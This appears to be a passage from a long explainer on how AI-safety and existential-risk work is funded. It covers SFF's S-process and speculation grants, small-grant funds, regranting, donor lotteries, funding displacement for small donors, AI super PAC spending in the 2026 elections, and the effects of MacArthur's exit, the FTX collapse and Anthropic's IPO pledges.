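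| Who directed the money | Recommenders | SFF's estimate beforehand | Amount recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | 6 | $6M to $12M | $14.97M |
| Freedom Track | 3 | $2M to $4M | $13.99M |
| Fairness Track | 3 | $2M to $4M | $1.8M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | none | no estimate | $3.58M |

On average, a Freedom Track recommender directed about $4.7 million and a Fairness Track recommender about $600,000. Tallinn's ratings of the recommenders therefore mattered as much as anything the recommenders wrote about applicants. He distributed only about a tenth of the money through the Synthetic Mean, the one part of the process that rewards broad agreement.

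Of the 88 recommendations that SFF listed, 30 had support from only one track and none from the Synthetic Mean. They include $754,000 for the biosecurity group SecureBio and $30,000 for ALLFED. MIRI received $1,561,000 of its $1,607,000 from the Freedom Track. Some of these grants probably depended on one person, but not all of them did, since each track has three or six people. In contrast, the research group FAR AI received $676,000 of its $919,000 from the Synthetic Mean. Many recommenders must have thought fairly well of it, though few put it at the top of their lists.

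Many of the judges and applicants come from the same small circle. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who both help lead MIRI, were Main Track recommenders that year. SFF's rules in 2021 barred recommenders from funding an organisation if they had a conflict of interest, but other recommenders could still fund it. This prevents the simplest kind of self-dealing, but recommenders can still favour people they work with, especially in a process that relies on personal enthusiasm.

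The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) regularly gives away more than it plans to. Every round listed in its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* from late 2022 to 2024 exceeded the top of its published estimate, and so did the 2025 round. For the main round of 2026, SFF expected to distribute $14 million to $28 million, but Tallinn and Moskovitz gave $63 million, more than twice the top of that range. The estimates may be deliberately cautious, but funders also seem willing to spend more after seeing the recommendations.

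### Speculation grants and matching pledges

An S-process round at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes six to eight months, which is too slow for applicants who need money sooner. So in 2022 SFF gave about 20 volunteers a combined $4 million to approve faster grants. In February 2025 there were about 40 of these "speculators", with roughly $20 million between them, according to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. A speculator can approve a grant within a week of the request, and most organisations receive the money within a month of approval.

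The speculators also decide who gets into the main round. More than 95 percent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had already won a speculation grant. An applicant therefore has to persuade one of about 40 speculators, and then one of about 12 recommenders.

SFF rewards speculators whose choices the recommenders later endorse. Suppose a speculator has a budget of $200,000 and approves a grant of $50,000. In the next round, the recommenders judge the grant to be worth as much as $33,000 spent on the best opportunity in the round. Tallinn decides how much money to return to all the speculators together, which sets a common multiplier. If the multiplier is 3, the new budget is

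$200,000 − $50,000 + 3 × $33,000 = $249,000

Speculators don't own any of this money and gain only the right to recommend more grants. SFF calls the arrangement "impact futures", but the recommenders are still forecasting impact, because they judge projects within months, when most have little to show. A speculator who wants a bigger budget should therefore back projects the next panel will like, and predicting those takes a different skill from predicting which projects will work. A speculator who cares more about a neglected idea can still fund it and accept a smaller budget.

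Speculators and recommenders mostly agreed in 2025, but seven organisations had received more in speculation grants than the recommenders thought they should get in total. The largest gap was at the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, which had received $235,000 against a recommendation of $85,000. Organisations keep the excess, which came to $590,000 across all seven.

Since 2025 SFF has also offered matching pledges, which are promises to match what an organisation raises from other donors, up to a limit. The rate varies, so an organisation that raises $100,000 could get another $50,000 (at 0.5 to 1) or $300,000 (at 3 to 1). The algorithm rates applicants higher if they accept part of their grant in this form, because it counts the outside money as part of the benefit. Matching pledges made up $9.7 million, or 28 percent, of the 2025 recommendations.

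A pledge tests whether a project with one enthusiastic backer can also attract other donors. MIRI's $1.6 million award included a $1,392,000 pledge, which MIRI could collect only if people outside the process also gave. SFF says it wants its grantees to depend less on SFF.

Other donors can use the recommenders' work without paying for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists where the algorithm would have put another $5 million or $15 million. METR would have received $220,000 of the first $5 million and $1.21 million of the full $15 million. For a donor with $20,000 to give and an evening to decide, this list is probably a better guide than reading websites, although it goes out of date as soon as another donor acts on it.

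Lightcone Commons lets more donors join the process. It is run by Lightcone Infrastructure, which helped develop the S-process software. According to *Lightcone Commons*, anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can take part, and the organisers plan a round every three months. When two donors want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. If one is giving $3 million and the other $1 million, they pay $30,000 and $10,000 towards a $40,000 project.

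The platform charges 5 percent of each grant, and Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says that 2 percentage points of this go to the evaluators. They would earn $400,000 from a $20 million round. The pay should attract better evaluators, but they earn nothing if they advise a donor to keep the money for next year. Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, calls the platform a strong version of an urgently needed idea. He had taken part in SFF's process four times and was about to become an evaluator for the new platform, so he knows the method well but isn't a neutral judge of it.

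### Small-grant funds

The S-process suits organisations better than individuals. Before applying, a researcher without an employer must find a charity to receive the money, and the average recommendation in 2025 was about $390,000. For years, someone who wanted $30,000 for six months of research was more likely to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund.

That fund took applications at any time, and a few managers, most of them part-time, decided on them. In early 2019 they voted independently and discussed the applications until they reached a consensus. The fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, by Asya Bergal and five others, lists 327 grants worth $12.16 million, an average of about $37,000. The managers approved 37 percent of all applications, or half of those they did not reject at first glance. The median wait for an answer was 29 days.

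Small grants take a lot of time to evaluate relative to their size. If a manager spends an average of three hours on each application and approves 37 percent, each grant takes about eight hours, including the time spent on rejections. At $37,000 a grant, giving away $1 million takes more than 200 hours. A foundation officer who spent 200 hours on a single $10 million grant would give away about ten times as much per hour. A small-grant fund therefore tends to fall behind when applications surge, and the delay is hardest on applicants who need an answer before they can quit a job.

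Some funders try to reduce this burden by asking applicants for less. Lightcone Infrastructure's earlier scheme, Lightspeed Grants, had about five evaluators and an application that took one to two hours, according to Lightcone's *Launching Lightspeed Grants*. It organised $9.62 million in grants in 2023, mostly with Tallinn's money. In autumn 2026 the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. The foundation offered about $10 million, promised a decision within eight weeks and said the first application should take under an hour. BlueDot's first 77 quick grants averaged only about $650, according to Landes, so a long investigation would cost more than the grant.

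### Regrantors

Regranting saves time by letting somebody who may already know the applicant decide. A regrantor who has worked with a young researcher for a year needs an afternoon to decide whether to give her $40,000, while a stranger might need a week and still get it wrong. Regrantors can also approach people who would never have applied.

When funders find grantees through friends, people outside those circles may never hear that the money exists, and people inside them may start to behave differently. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived foundation, gave many people ("regrantors") budgets to make grants to others. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026) reported hearing that groups of friends began to perform for the regrantors among them. He had also heard at least one story of a regrantor funding people they found attractive.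 These are rumours, and he named nobody, but any system that lets one person give money to acquaintances without a second opinion makes such favouritism easy.

The Future Fund kept its regrantors' names private to avoid distorting friendships. Austin Chen of Manifund replied to Young that he respected the reasoning but suspected the secrecy had not really worked. Manifund names its regrantors publicly, which lets outsiders check for conflicts of interest but also lets people seeking grants know whom to flatter. Chen thought the biggest mistakes of 2022 were grants that funders failed to make. If he is right, stricter rules could make matters worse, because they would mostly prevent grants.

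### Donor lotteries

Researching grants properly takes about as long for $5,000 as for $100,000, so for most small donors it is not worth the time. A donor lottery solves this problem by pooling donors' money and choosing one donor at random to decide where all of it goes. Each donor's chance of winning is proportional to their contribution. Someone who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 pool has a 5 percent chance of directing $100,000, and so directs $5,000 on average, the same amount as without the lottery.

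Suppose that 50 hours of research would make a donor's money 20 percent more effective, and that the donor values those hours at $2,500. For a gift of $5,000, the research adds only $1,000 of value, so it isn't worth doing. For a pool of $100,000, it adds $20,000, a net gain of $17,500. Each of the 20 donors who put $5,000 into the lottery has a 5 percent chance of being the one who does the research, and the other 19 don't have to do any. The lottery is therefore worth an extra $875 to each donor on average.

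Donors in the effective altruism movement have run several donor lotteries. Adam Gleave, an AI researcher, won the right to direct $100,000 in the 2017 lottery and gave most of it to ALLFED, a group that many donors would have found too strange to fund. But winners don't have to research their grants, and the other donors may dislike their choices. The odds are fair, but a donor who loses five times in a row has had no say in how any of that money was spent. Each winner also lacks the experience that managers of a permanent fund gain from their earlier grants.

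| Method | Speed | Cost of choosing | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-process | 6 to 8 months, or a few weeks for a speculation grant | High: up to a dozen recommenders and several long meetings | One person's mistaken enthusiasm gets a project funded |
| Small-grant fund | About a month at the median | High for each dollar given | Overloaded managers and late answers |
| Regranting | As fast as one person can decide | Low | Favouritism, and good strangers who never hear of the money |
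| Donor lottery | Whenever the winner is ready | Low: one person's research | A careless or eccentric winner decides everything |

### How the grants turned out

Funders describe how they choose grants much more often than they check the results. In 2021 the researcher Nuño Sempere used mainly public information to check the outcomes of 28 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019. He set aside five because of conflicts of interest and compared the outcomes of the other 23 with what the fund had apparently hoped for.

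| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 13% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Too little information | 6 | 26% |

Sempere could judge 17 of the 23 grants, and 11 of those (65 percent) did at least as well as expected. Depending on how the other six turned out, the share for all 23 could be anywhere from 48 to 74 percent. It is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because grantees with good results are more likely to publish them.

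This is a respectable record for grants to people who were often unknown. It does not show whether the fund's money did much good overall, because success was measured against the fund's expectations. A small project that produced the report it promised counts as a success, and so does a project that founded a new line of research. If a few grants produce most of the value, as Karnofsky argued, a funder should care much more about how valuable the best of the six unexpected successes was than about how many there were.

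Scott Alexander, who runs a small grants programme through his blog Astral Codex Ten, later rated his own grants out of ten. Part of his review appears on the *Open Philanthropy* page of a wiki about the blog. He gave ten out of ten to a project developing a drug called oxfendazole against parasitic worms. Its team had completed several studies and attracted another $1.6 million from Open Philanthropy, but was still early in the drug approval process. The project had done what he hoped by that date, though no patient had yet benefited. Follow-on funding arrives quickly and is easy to count, but another funder may be impressed because the first grant worked or because the two funders have similar tastes.

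Open Philanthropy has tested its own judgement more strictly. Its staff often write down forecasts when they recommend a grant, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee will hire three researchers within two years. In 2022 Javier Prieto, who worked there, analysed about 740 forecasts whose dates had passed. A summary quoted on the same wiki page says the forecasters' calibration was great and their accuracy was better than chance but "not super impressive".

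Forecasts are calibrated if things given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time. Accuracy also requires telling likely successes from likely failures. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored about 0.22. If 60 percent of grantees hit their targets, a forecaster who gave every grantee a 60 percent chance would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.24 without distinguishing between those who would succeed and those who would fail.

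So professional grantmakers, who spend far longer on each grant than a part-time fund manager can, predicted how grants would turn out only slightly better than somebody who knew just the average success rate. The comparison is a little unfair to them because they made forecasts about grants they had already decided to recommend, after turning down the weakest candidates, and ranking good applicants is harder than separating good from bad. However, staff usually scored their own forecasts, which may have made the results look better. If nobody can reliably pick the best of a good group, there is less reason to make many people agree before funding a project, and more reason to give several people separate budgets.

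None of these reviews followed rejected applicants, a gap that more careful scoring would not fill. Some of those applicants found money elsewhere and did the same work, and some successful grantees would have done so too. In its review of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, Open Philanthropy did ask which projects would have happened without the funding. Outsiders can't examine some grants. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, about one in six, asked the fund not to publish a report on their grant. They may have had good reasons, such as an employer who did not know they were looking for other work.

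Nobody can observe whether a grant made extinction less likely. A reviewer can check that a researcher wrote the promised paper, then ask whether other researchers used it and whether a company or government changed anything as a result. The later results matter more, but they often take much longer to appear than the year or two after which most funders review their grants.

SFF's published lists would allow a better test of its method. About a third of its 2025 recommendations had support from only one track. If those projects include more failures but also more of the great successes, SFF is right to let enthusiasts decide. SFF's list of where another $5 million would have gone also includes groups that just missed out, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which would have received $360,000. In 2030 somebody could compare such groups with those that barely got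 in, probably for less than the cost of an average SFF grant.

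## When does a small donation add anything beside a large funder's?

A donor with $20,000 could pick one of the groups that just missed out in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round and pay it within days. But if another large funder already plans to support that group, the gift mostly saves that funder $20,000. This is called funding displacement: one donor's gift leads another donor to give less to the same project. It is the main reason people doubt that small donations matter in fields with billionaire backers.

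### Two donors and one gap

GiveWell, a charity that researches where to give, faced a donor coordination problem in 2014. Its *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* imagines two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to cover a charity's entire $100,000 shortfall. If either learns that the other will pay, that donor does best by giving the charity nothing and spending the $100,000 elsewhere. Each therefore has a reason to hide their plans and wait, which leaves the charity without money that both want it to have.

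GiveWell preferred that Alice and Bob be honest and each pay half. Michelle Hutchinson, commenting on the post, suggested that if they trusted each other's judgement, one could pay the full $100,000 and the two could choose the next-best charity together.

Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was in Bob's position. It expected to give slightly more that year than all of GiveWell's individual donors combined. It could have waited until the end of December and topped up each charity to a target. An individual's choice between charities would then have made no difference, because Good Ventures would have given less to the chosen charity and more to the others. To avoid this, it announced its grants before most people gave.

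A donor told GiveWell privately about a planned gift of $1 million to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought the charity should raise $6.3 million in all, and the donor thought it should raise more. If GiveWell had responded by steering $1 million from other donors elsewhere, the total would have stayed at $6.3 million. If the donor had kept quiet until everyone else had given, it would have been $7.3 million. They settled on $6.8 million, so the donor's gift increased the charity's income by $500,000. Because the donor had told GiveWell about the gift in advance, the other $500,000 replaced money that other donors would have given.

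### What a displaced dollar is worth

Displaced money doesn't vanish, because the large funder can spend it on something else. The value of a gift, as a share of its face value, is

value = (1 − p) + p × r

Suppose a large funder would otherwise have paid 80 percent of a $10,000 gift, and its next-best grant is half as good as the project. The gift then adds $2,000 to the project and frees $8,000 of the funder's money for work half as good, so it does 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 times as much good as adding the full $10,000 to the project. A project that is only 0.7 times as good, but that the large funder would never support, is the better choice. The first project would be better if the large funder would have paid less than 60 percent.

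A donor has to judge r by their own values. For someone who thinks the large funder's other grants are useless, r is zero and the gift is worth only 0.2.

The large funder's rules affect p. In *Technical and Philosophical Questions That Might Affect Our Grantmaking*, Muehlhauser (2017) wrote that Open Philanthropy typically avoided providing more than half of an organisation's money, sometimes by matching what everyone else gave. Under such a rule, p is negative because a small donor's $10,000 brings in another $10,000 from the funder. If the funder's money would otherwise have gone to something half as good, the gift is worth 1.5 times its face value.

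Muehlhauser worried that matching gave some donors a reason to give early and others a reason to wait. Matching was also never a firm rule. Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, later said that the organization sometimes supplied 95 percent of a group's budget, and that each dollar from other donors led it to add less than a dollar. A small donor who is counting on a match can ask the funder whether there is one.

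In 2015 Good Ventures tried a third approach, splitting, in which the large funder pays what it considers its fair share and leaves the rest to others. The economist S. Nageeb Ali told Open Philanthropy (2016) that this was defensible because it does not require talking to every donor and does not discourage them from giving. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objected that splitting treats small donors as opponents without cause, and that Good Ventures was far bigger than the rest. But if two donors favour the same charity and disagree about which is second best, it seems unfair for either to pay for their shared first choice alone.

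Splitting protects small donors less well when a charity can carry money over. Suppose the large funder pays half of the charity's funding gap every year, and a small donor gives $10,000 that the charity saves. The next year's gap is $10,000 smaller, so the funder pays $5,000 less. The charity is now only $5,000 ahead, so the funder pays $2,500 less the year after, and so on until the funder has paid nearly $10,000 less in total. A one-off project with a deadline avoids this because it has no gap the next year.

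### The 2021 debate

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued that small donations were still worth making even though donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism causes by 2021. In his example, a donor gives $1,000 to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group that Open Philanthropy also supported. Either the centre ends up with $1,000 more, or Open Philanthropy gives it $1,000 less and spends the money on something else it likes. In both cases, Todd wrote, the gift does about as much good as Open Philanthropy's last $1,000. He added that small donors could sometimes do better by finding projects that large funders miss.

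A "red team" essay, written to attack Todd's case, started from the opposite assumption that there is little reason to think a project is good if Open Philanthropy does not fund it, or that it needs more money if Open Philanthropy does. The essay's best point was that displaced money might not be spent elsewhere. Todd would be right if Open Philanthropy spent a fixed amount each year. But if it instead funded everything above some standard of cost-effectiveness, or everything its staff had time to assess, the displaced $1,000 would go unspent. The essay argued that limited staff time was the most plausible constraint on its spending, since by Todd's own estimate the movement was giving away only about 1 percent of its capital a year.

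Todd replied that large donors do intend to spend their money eventually, and that they lower their standard as they get more of it. Suppose donors have $10 billion for protecting the long-term future. The first $1 billion does 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion does 100, and the $100 billion after that does 10. The donors' money averages 190 units per dollar, but their last dollar does only 100, as would each dollar of an extra $1 million from small donors. Another $10 billion from a new billionaire would average only 19 units per dollar, because $9 billion of it would go to opportunities that do 10.

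Critics asked what a research group would do with 1 percent more money once it had hired everyone worth hiring. Todd replied that a single group can hit this limit, but money can move to other groups. Critics also argued that waiting makes little sense if AI may soon become dangerous, because money still in the bank by then can't help prevent the danger. This second objection is stronger, and Todd himself thought 1 percent a year was too low.

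Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute who also advised Open Philanthropy, had made a stronger claim in 2016, that small donors should expect to do at least as much good per dollar as a giant funder does with its last dollar. They can always give to a project the large funder is supporting and email the funder to ask it to cut its own grant by the same amount. The funder can then spend the saved money as it thinks best, using its own staff and research. A donor lottery also gives small donors a chance to direct a large sum and research properly how to spend it. Donors who choose their own projects are therefore betting that those projects will do more good than the large funder's last dollar.

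Shulman thought that many such bets were good, and that the best size for a donor was between $100,000 and $100 million. His main evidence was a fund he had advised, which backed the Future of Life Institute and 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy was active in those areas. But the fund's advantage came largely from being early. Nick Beckstead, who helped run it, reported that good neglected projects became harder to find once Open Philanthropy arrived.

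### What has changed since 2021

Large funders now spend much faster than they used to. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, expects to commit about six times as much to AI and biosecurity in 2026 as it did in 2024. If a small donation pays for work that a large funder would have supported, the money this frees is therefore less likely to go unspent, which removes much of the red team's best objection.

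Small donors can still do as much good per dollar as a large funder's last dollar, as Shulman said, but that dollar probably does less good than it did in 2025. If returns to AI-safety funding are logarithmic, an extra dollar will do less than a third as much good in 2026, when funding is expected to reach $1.85 billion, as it did in 2025, when funding was $570 million. Money from Anthropic's newly rich staff may reduce the value of an extra dollar further.

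Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has less staff time for each dollar it gives than it did in 2016, when Shulman calculated that it was giving away well over $1,000 per staff hour. With $1 billion in grants and about 75 staff, the figure for 2026 would be roughly $6,700. A donor who spends 20 hours on a $10,000 gift is giving away $500 an hour, and can read an application far more closely. This is an advantage for donors who find and check new projects, but not for those who top up grants Coefficient has already made, because its staff have already assessed them.

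The easy ways to give have changed too. Todd said that if he had to give at once, he would probably choose the Long-Term Future Fund, but that fund closed in August 2026. Shulman said in 2016 that there seemed to be no way to give directly to Open Philanthropy, but the organization, now called Coefficient, takes large sums from other donors.

### Speed and local knowledge

Suppose a researcher's fellowship ends in January, and the fund she has applied to will decide in April. A friend's $15,000 could keep her working until then. The gift would pay for three months of research, which may be all it does if the fund rejects her application. If the fund approves it, the gift may also have kept her from taking another job.

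Large funders can also move quickly, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund does with its speculation grants. A small donor has an advantage in speed mostly for sums too small to be worth a large funder's attention.

Donors have a better reason to give directly when they know the recipient personally. Someone who has shared an office with a person for two years knows things about them that an application form won't show. Todd suggested paying for that person's graduate study, career change or first months on a new project. He also warned that large funders had already considered and rejected many of the groups that said they needed money.

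A small donor without special knowledge will usually choose badly among the proposals a large funder has passed over. For example, if 20 of 100 proposals deserve funding, and a large funder with decent but imperfect judgement picks 14 of those and 6 of the others, only 6 of the remaining 80 are good. That is 7.5 percent, compared with 20 percent at the start. It helps to ask applicants who has turned them down and why. A rejection because the project was too small, or because the money ran out, is weak evidence about its quality. The endorsed projects that grantmaking.ai could not pay for are an example.

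Friendship also distorts judgement, and it is awkward to stop paying a friend whose project is failing. Asking a second person to review the plan takes little effort and gives the donor an excuse to say no.

### Independence and reputation

An organisation with one funder can't easily disagree with it. Karnofsky, himself a funder, called such relationships unhealthy because the grantee worries it could lose everything by annoying the funder. The problem is worse for groups that judge AI companies. If an evaluator took most of its money from the OpenAI Foundation, few people would trust its reports on OpenAI.

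But small gifts make an organisation independent only if there are enough of them. Ten donors who give $5,000 each supply 1 percent of a $5 million budget, and the organisation would still collapse if its main funder left. The donors also have to choose independently where to give, because those who copy Coefficient's list will probably leave when Coefficient does.

American tax law gives small gifts a more definite use. To keep the favourable status of a public charity, an organisation normally has to show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public, government or other public charities. Money from any one private donor counts only up to 2 percent of the total. If a group raises $5 million in five years, a foundation that gives $4 million of it adds just $100,000 to the public share. Small donors can supply what is missing, and the foundation can't do it for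 them, however rich it is. (A group can sometimes pass with only 10 percent if it has other evidence of public support.)

Large funders also avoid some projects that might embarrass them. Shulman gave the example of a foundation that pays for critical study of religious texts while asking religious leaders for help with something else. A scandal over one grant could damage dozens of others. A private donor has much less to lose, though the rest of the field may suffer too. The red-team essay suggested looking for grants that would embarrass the donor in front of parents, friends or an employer. That may help donors find projects that large funders avoid, but many embarrassing projects are simply bad. Todd did not think that reputational risk created one of the main opportunities for small donors.

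### Political giving in the United States

Unlike charitable donations, direct gifts to a candidate are capped by law, so a billionaire can give no more than any other donor. In the 2026 elections, one person could give a candidate for Congress at most $7,000, half for the primary and half for the general election. No large donor could fill the rest of the gap, so p in the formula above is close to zero. Two hundred people giving the maximum would provide $1.4 million. Only American citizens and permanent residents may give, which rules out many of the people who fund AI safety.

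The limit does not apply to super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on advertising but may not coordinate with candidates. Still, candidates control the money they receive directly, and broadcasters must charge them lower rates for advertisements close to an election.

Tax rules create another gap. Gifts to ordinary charities are tax-deductible, but those charities may not support candidates and can lobby only within limits. Non-profits known as 501(c)(4)s can lobby freely and do some election work, but their donors get no deduction. For someone whose deduction saves 30 cents on the dollar, giving $10,000 to a charity costs $7,000, so a political gift has to do about 43 percent more good per dollar to be the better choice. These rules make political money scarce among rich donors and foundations, but most Americans take the standard deduction and so lose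 little or nothing by giving politically.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. It started with about $100 million, including $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

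*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

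The table shows some of the main results. The sums come from Stan and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending for lighter regulation | Spending for stronger safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | More than $8.1M against Alex Bores | About $15M for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8M for Darline Graham | None listed | Graham lost |
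| Colorado 8th District | None listed | $600,000 against Gabe Evans, and $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in his primary | Rutinel beat Evans |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska Senate | None listed | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in his primary | Ricketts won |

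Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, lost even though super PACs spent nearly twice as much supporting him as opposing him. But Leading the Future's spending against him also achieved little, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had campaigned on AI safety too. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as a group of workers and activists, provided the money spent against Buckhout. A super PAC funded by one cryptocurrency billionaire spent the $977,000 supporting Rutinel. Not all the money on the side of stronger safeguards therefore came from Anthropic's circle, and little of it came from small donations.

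These results are weak evidence about what the money did. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, as Stan reported from a tally by Fortune, but they might have lost anyway. Democrats won control of Congress, and Chow (2026) reported in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Other big spenders also did badly, as Gioino (2026) found in *‘This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics’*. Super PACs can also improve their record by backing candidates who are certain to win. White (2026) wrote in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency groups won the races they were always going to win, while most of their money in competitive races backed losers.

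Curi (2026) reports in *Three questions that will define AI's political power* that the two networks' advertisements largely avoided AI, so voters may not have known it was the reason for the spending. A candidate who won with the networks' help did not necessarily win because of a position on AI, but may remember who paid. Sam Altman, whose colleague Greg Brockman is one of Leading the Future's biggest donors, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

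For a small donor, when to give probably matters more than which of the two networks to support. State legislators wrote both the RAISE Act and California's SB 53, and campaigns for a state legislature usually cost far less than campaigns for Congress. A few hundred dollars can be noticeable in a state race, before anyone has a reason to spend against the candidate. By the time Bores ran for Congress, the two networks were spending about $23 million on him, and another $1,000 for either side would have been less than 0.01 percent of the total.

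## What happens when a main funder leaves or a much larger one arrives?

A small donor who relies on a large funder to support a project assumes that the funder will still be supporting it next year. At the start of the 2020s, the MacArthur Foundation decided to stop funding nuclear work. In November 2022, the FTX Future Fund, which had within months become one of the biggest funders of AI safety and pandemic prevention, collapsed in about a week. The founders and staff of AI companies have since promised far more than either funder ever gave, but little of that money has reached anyone working on existential risk.

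### MacArthur's exit from nuclear work

From 2015 to 2020, MacArthur gave nearly $17 million a year for nuclear work, about 35 percent of all foundation funding for it. Its main goal was to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate existing stocks. Outside evaluators saw no clear route to that goal, and the foundation decided to stop funding nuclear work.

MacArthur left the field slowly, spreading $30 million in final grants over three years, so grantees had time to look for other money. It is hard to name an institute that closed only because MacArthur left. Such an exit usually does less visible damage, such as leaving a research post unfilled. The field also had other setbacks. In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute that housed a project on the history of nuclear proliferation.

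MacArthur's departure reduced total spending on nuclear risk by only 0.4 percent, if the rough guess of $4 billion a year is right. But MacArthur funded outside criticism of governments' nuclear policies, which governments rarely pay for.

No single funder has taken MacArthur's place. Longview hired Carl Robichaud, who had run the Carnegie Corporation's nuclear grants, to build its own programme. In 2025, Carnegie, Longview and two other funders pledged $10.2 million over two years. That is $5.1 million a year, less than a third of what MacArthur used to give, though the funders hope to raise more. Robichaud told Axios that people might look back on 2025 as the time when the field revived. James McKeon of Carnegie said that success in nuclear policy "means long-term investment", which the fund can provide only if somebody renews it after two years.

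MacArthur's exit made other people's gifts more valuable. If returns are logarithmic, cutting foundation money from $47 million to $30 million a year makes the next dollar worth about one and a half times as much. But small donors could not have filled the gap, because that would have required about 24,000 people giving $690 a year, the average gift to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund.

### The collapse of FTX

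Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the Future Fund's main backer. When it opened in February 2022, the fund planned to give at least $100 million that year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy committed to AI and biosecurity in all of 2024. The Future Fund does not seem to have published how much it paid out.

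On 10 November the fund's staff resigned together and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Bankman-Fried had taken billions of dollars from FTX's customers, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

Grantees who had already received their money risked a clawback, a demand to return it so that the bankrupt company could repay its creditors. Under American law, these demands can cover payments made in the two years before a bankruptcy, and sometimes earlier ones. Suppliers who had sold FTX something in good faith and at a fair price could keep their payments, but charities had a weaker defence because they had given nothing in return. FTX's new managers invited recipients to return money voluntarily and warned that giving the same amount to another charity would not protect them.

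Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to repay all $26.8 million it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center said it would return its $1.25 million grant. FTX's lawyers sought information about $6.5 million that the Center for AI Safety had received between May and September 2022.

Other funders offered emergency help. Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose grants had fallen through, but paused most other new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out how much more it would have to cover. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered quick funding through its speculation grants. Some grantees needed only enough for next month's rent, so small funders were useful too. Nonlinear, a very small charity, offered to help grantees who needed less than $10,000 to get by, and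 its form took under ten minutes to fill in.

Nobody seems to have published a full account of how the Future Fund's grantees fared. The best-known organisations survived. The Alignment Research Center's evaluators were testing GPT-4 within months, and CAIS published its statement on extinction in May 2023. Both had other donors, whereas a researcher who had quit a job to live on a Future Fund grant might have had none. Applicants also moved to funders with less money. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund publicly appealed for donations, and Open Philanthropy promised it two dollars for every dollar others gave, up to a limit.

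MacArthur's grantees had about three years to adjust to losing their funding, while the Future Fund's had a day. A funder that plans to leave can reduce the harm by paying for one or two more years in advance. Grantees can protect themselves by not hiring on the basis of money they have been promised but haven't received.

### Promises and payments from AI fortunes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. At the offering price of $83 a share, that is worth $112 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

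The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, estimated that the 5 percent stake would be worth $100 billion if the share sale valued the company at $2 trillion. At the offering price, it is worth about $56 billion.

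The fund will be a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) points out that a private foundation would have to file public tax returns and pay out a minimum share of its assets each year. That minimum is about 5 percent, or $2.8 billion a year on $56 billion, which is more than all the philanthropy Manifund expected for AI safety in 2026. Anthropic's fund will have no minimum payout. The company has promised to report on the fund's activities but can choose how much to disclose.

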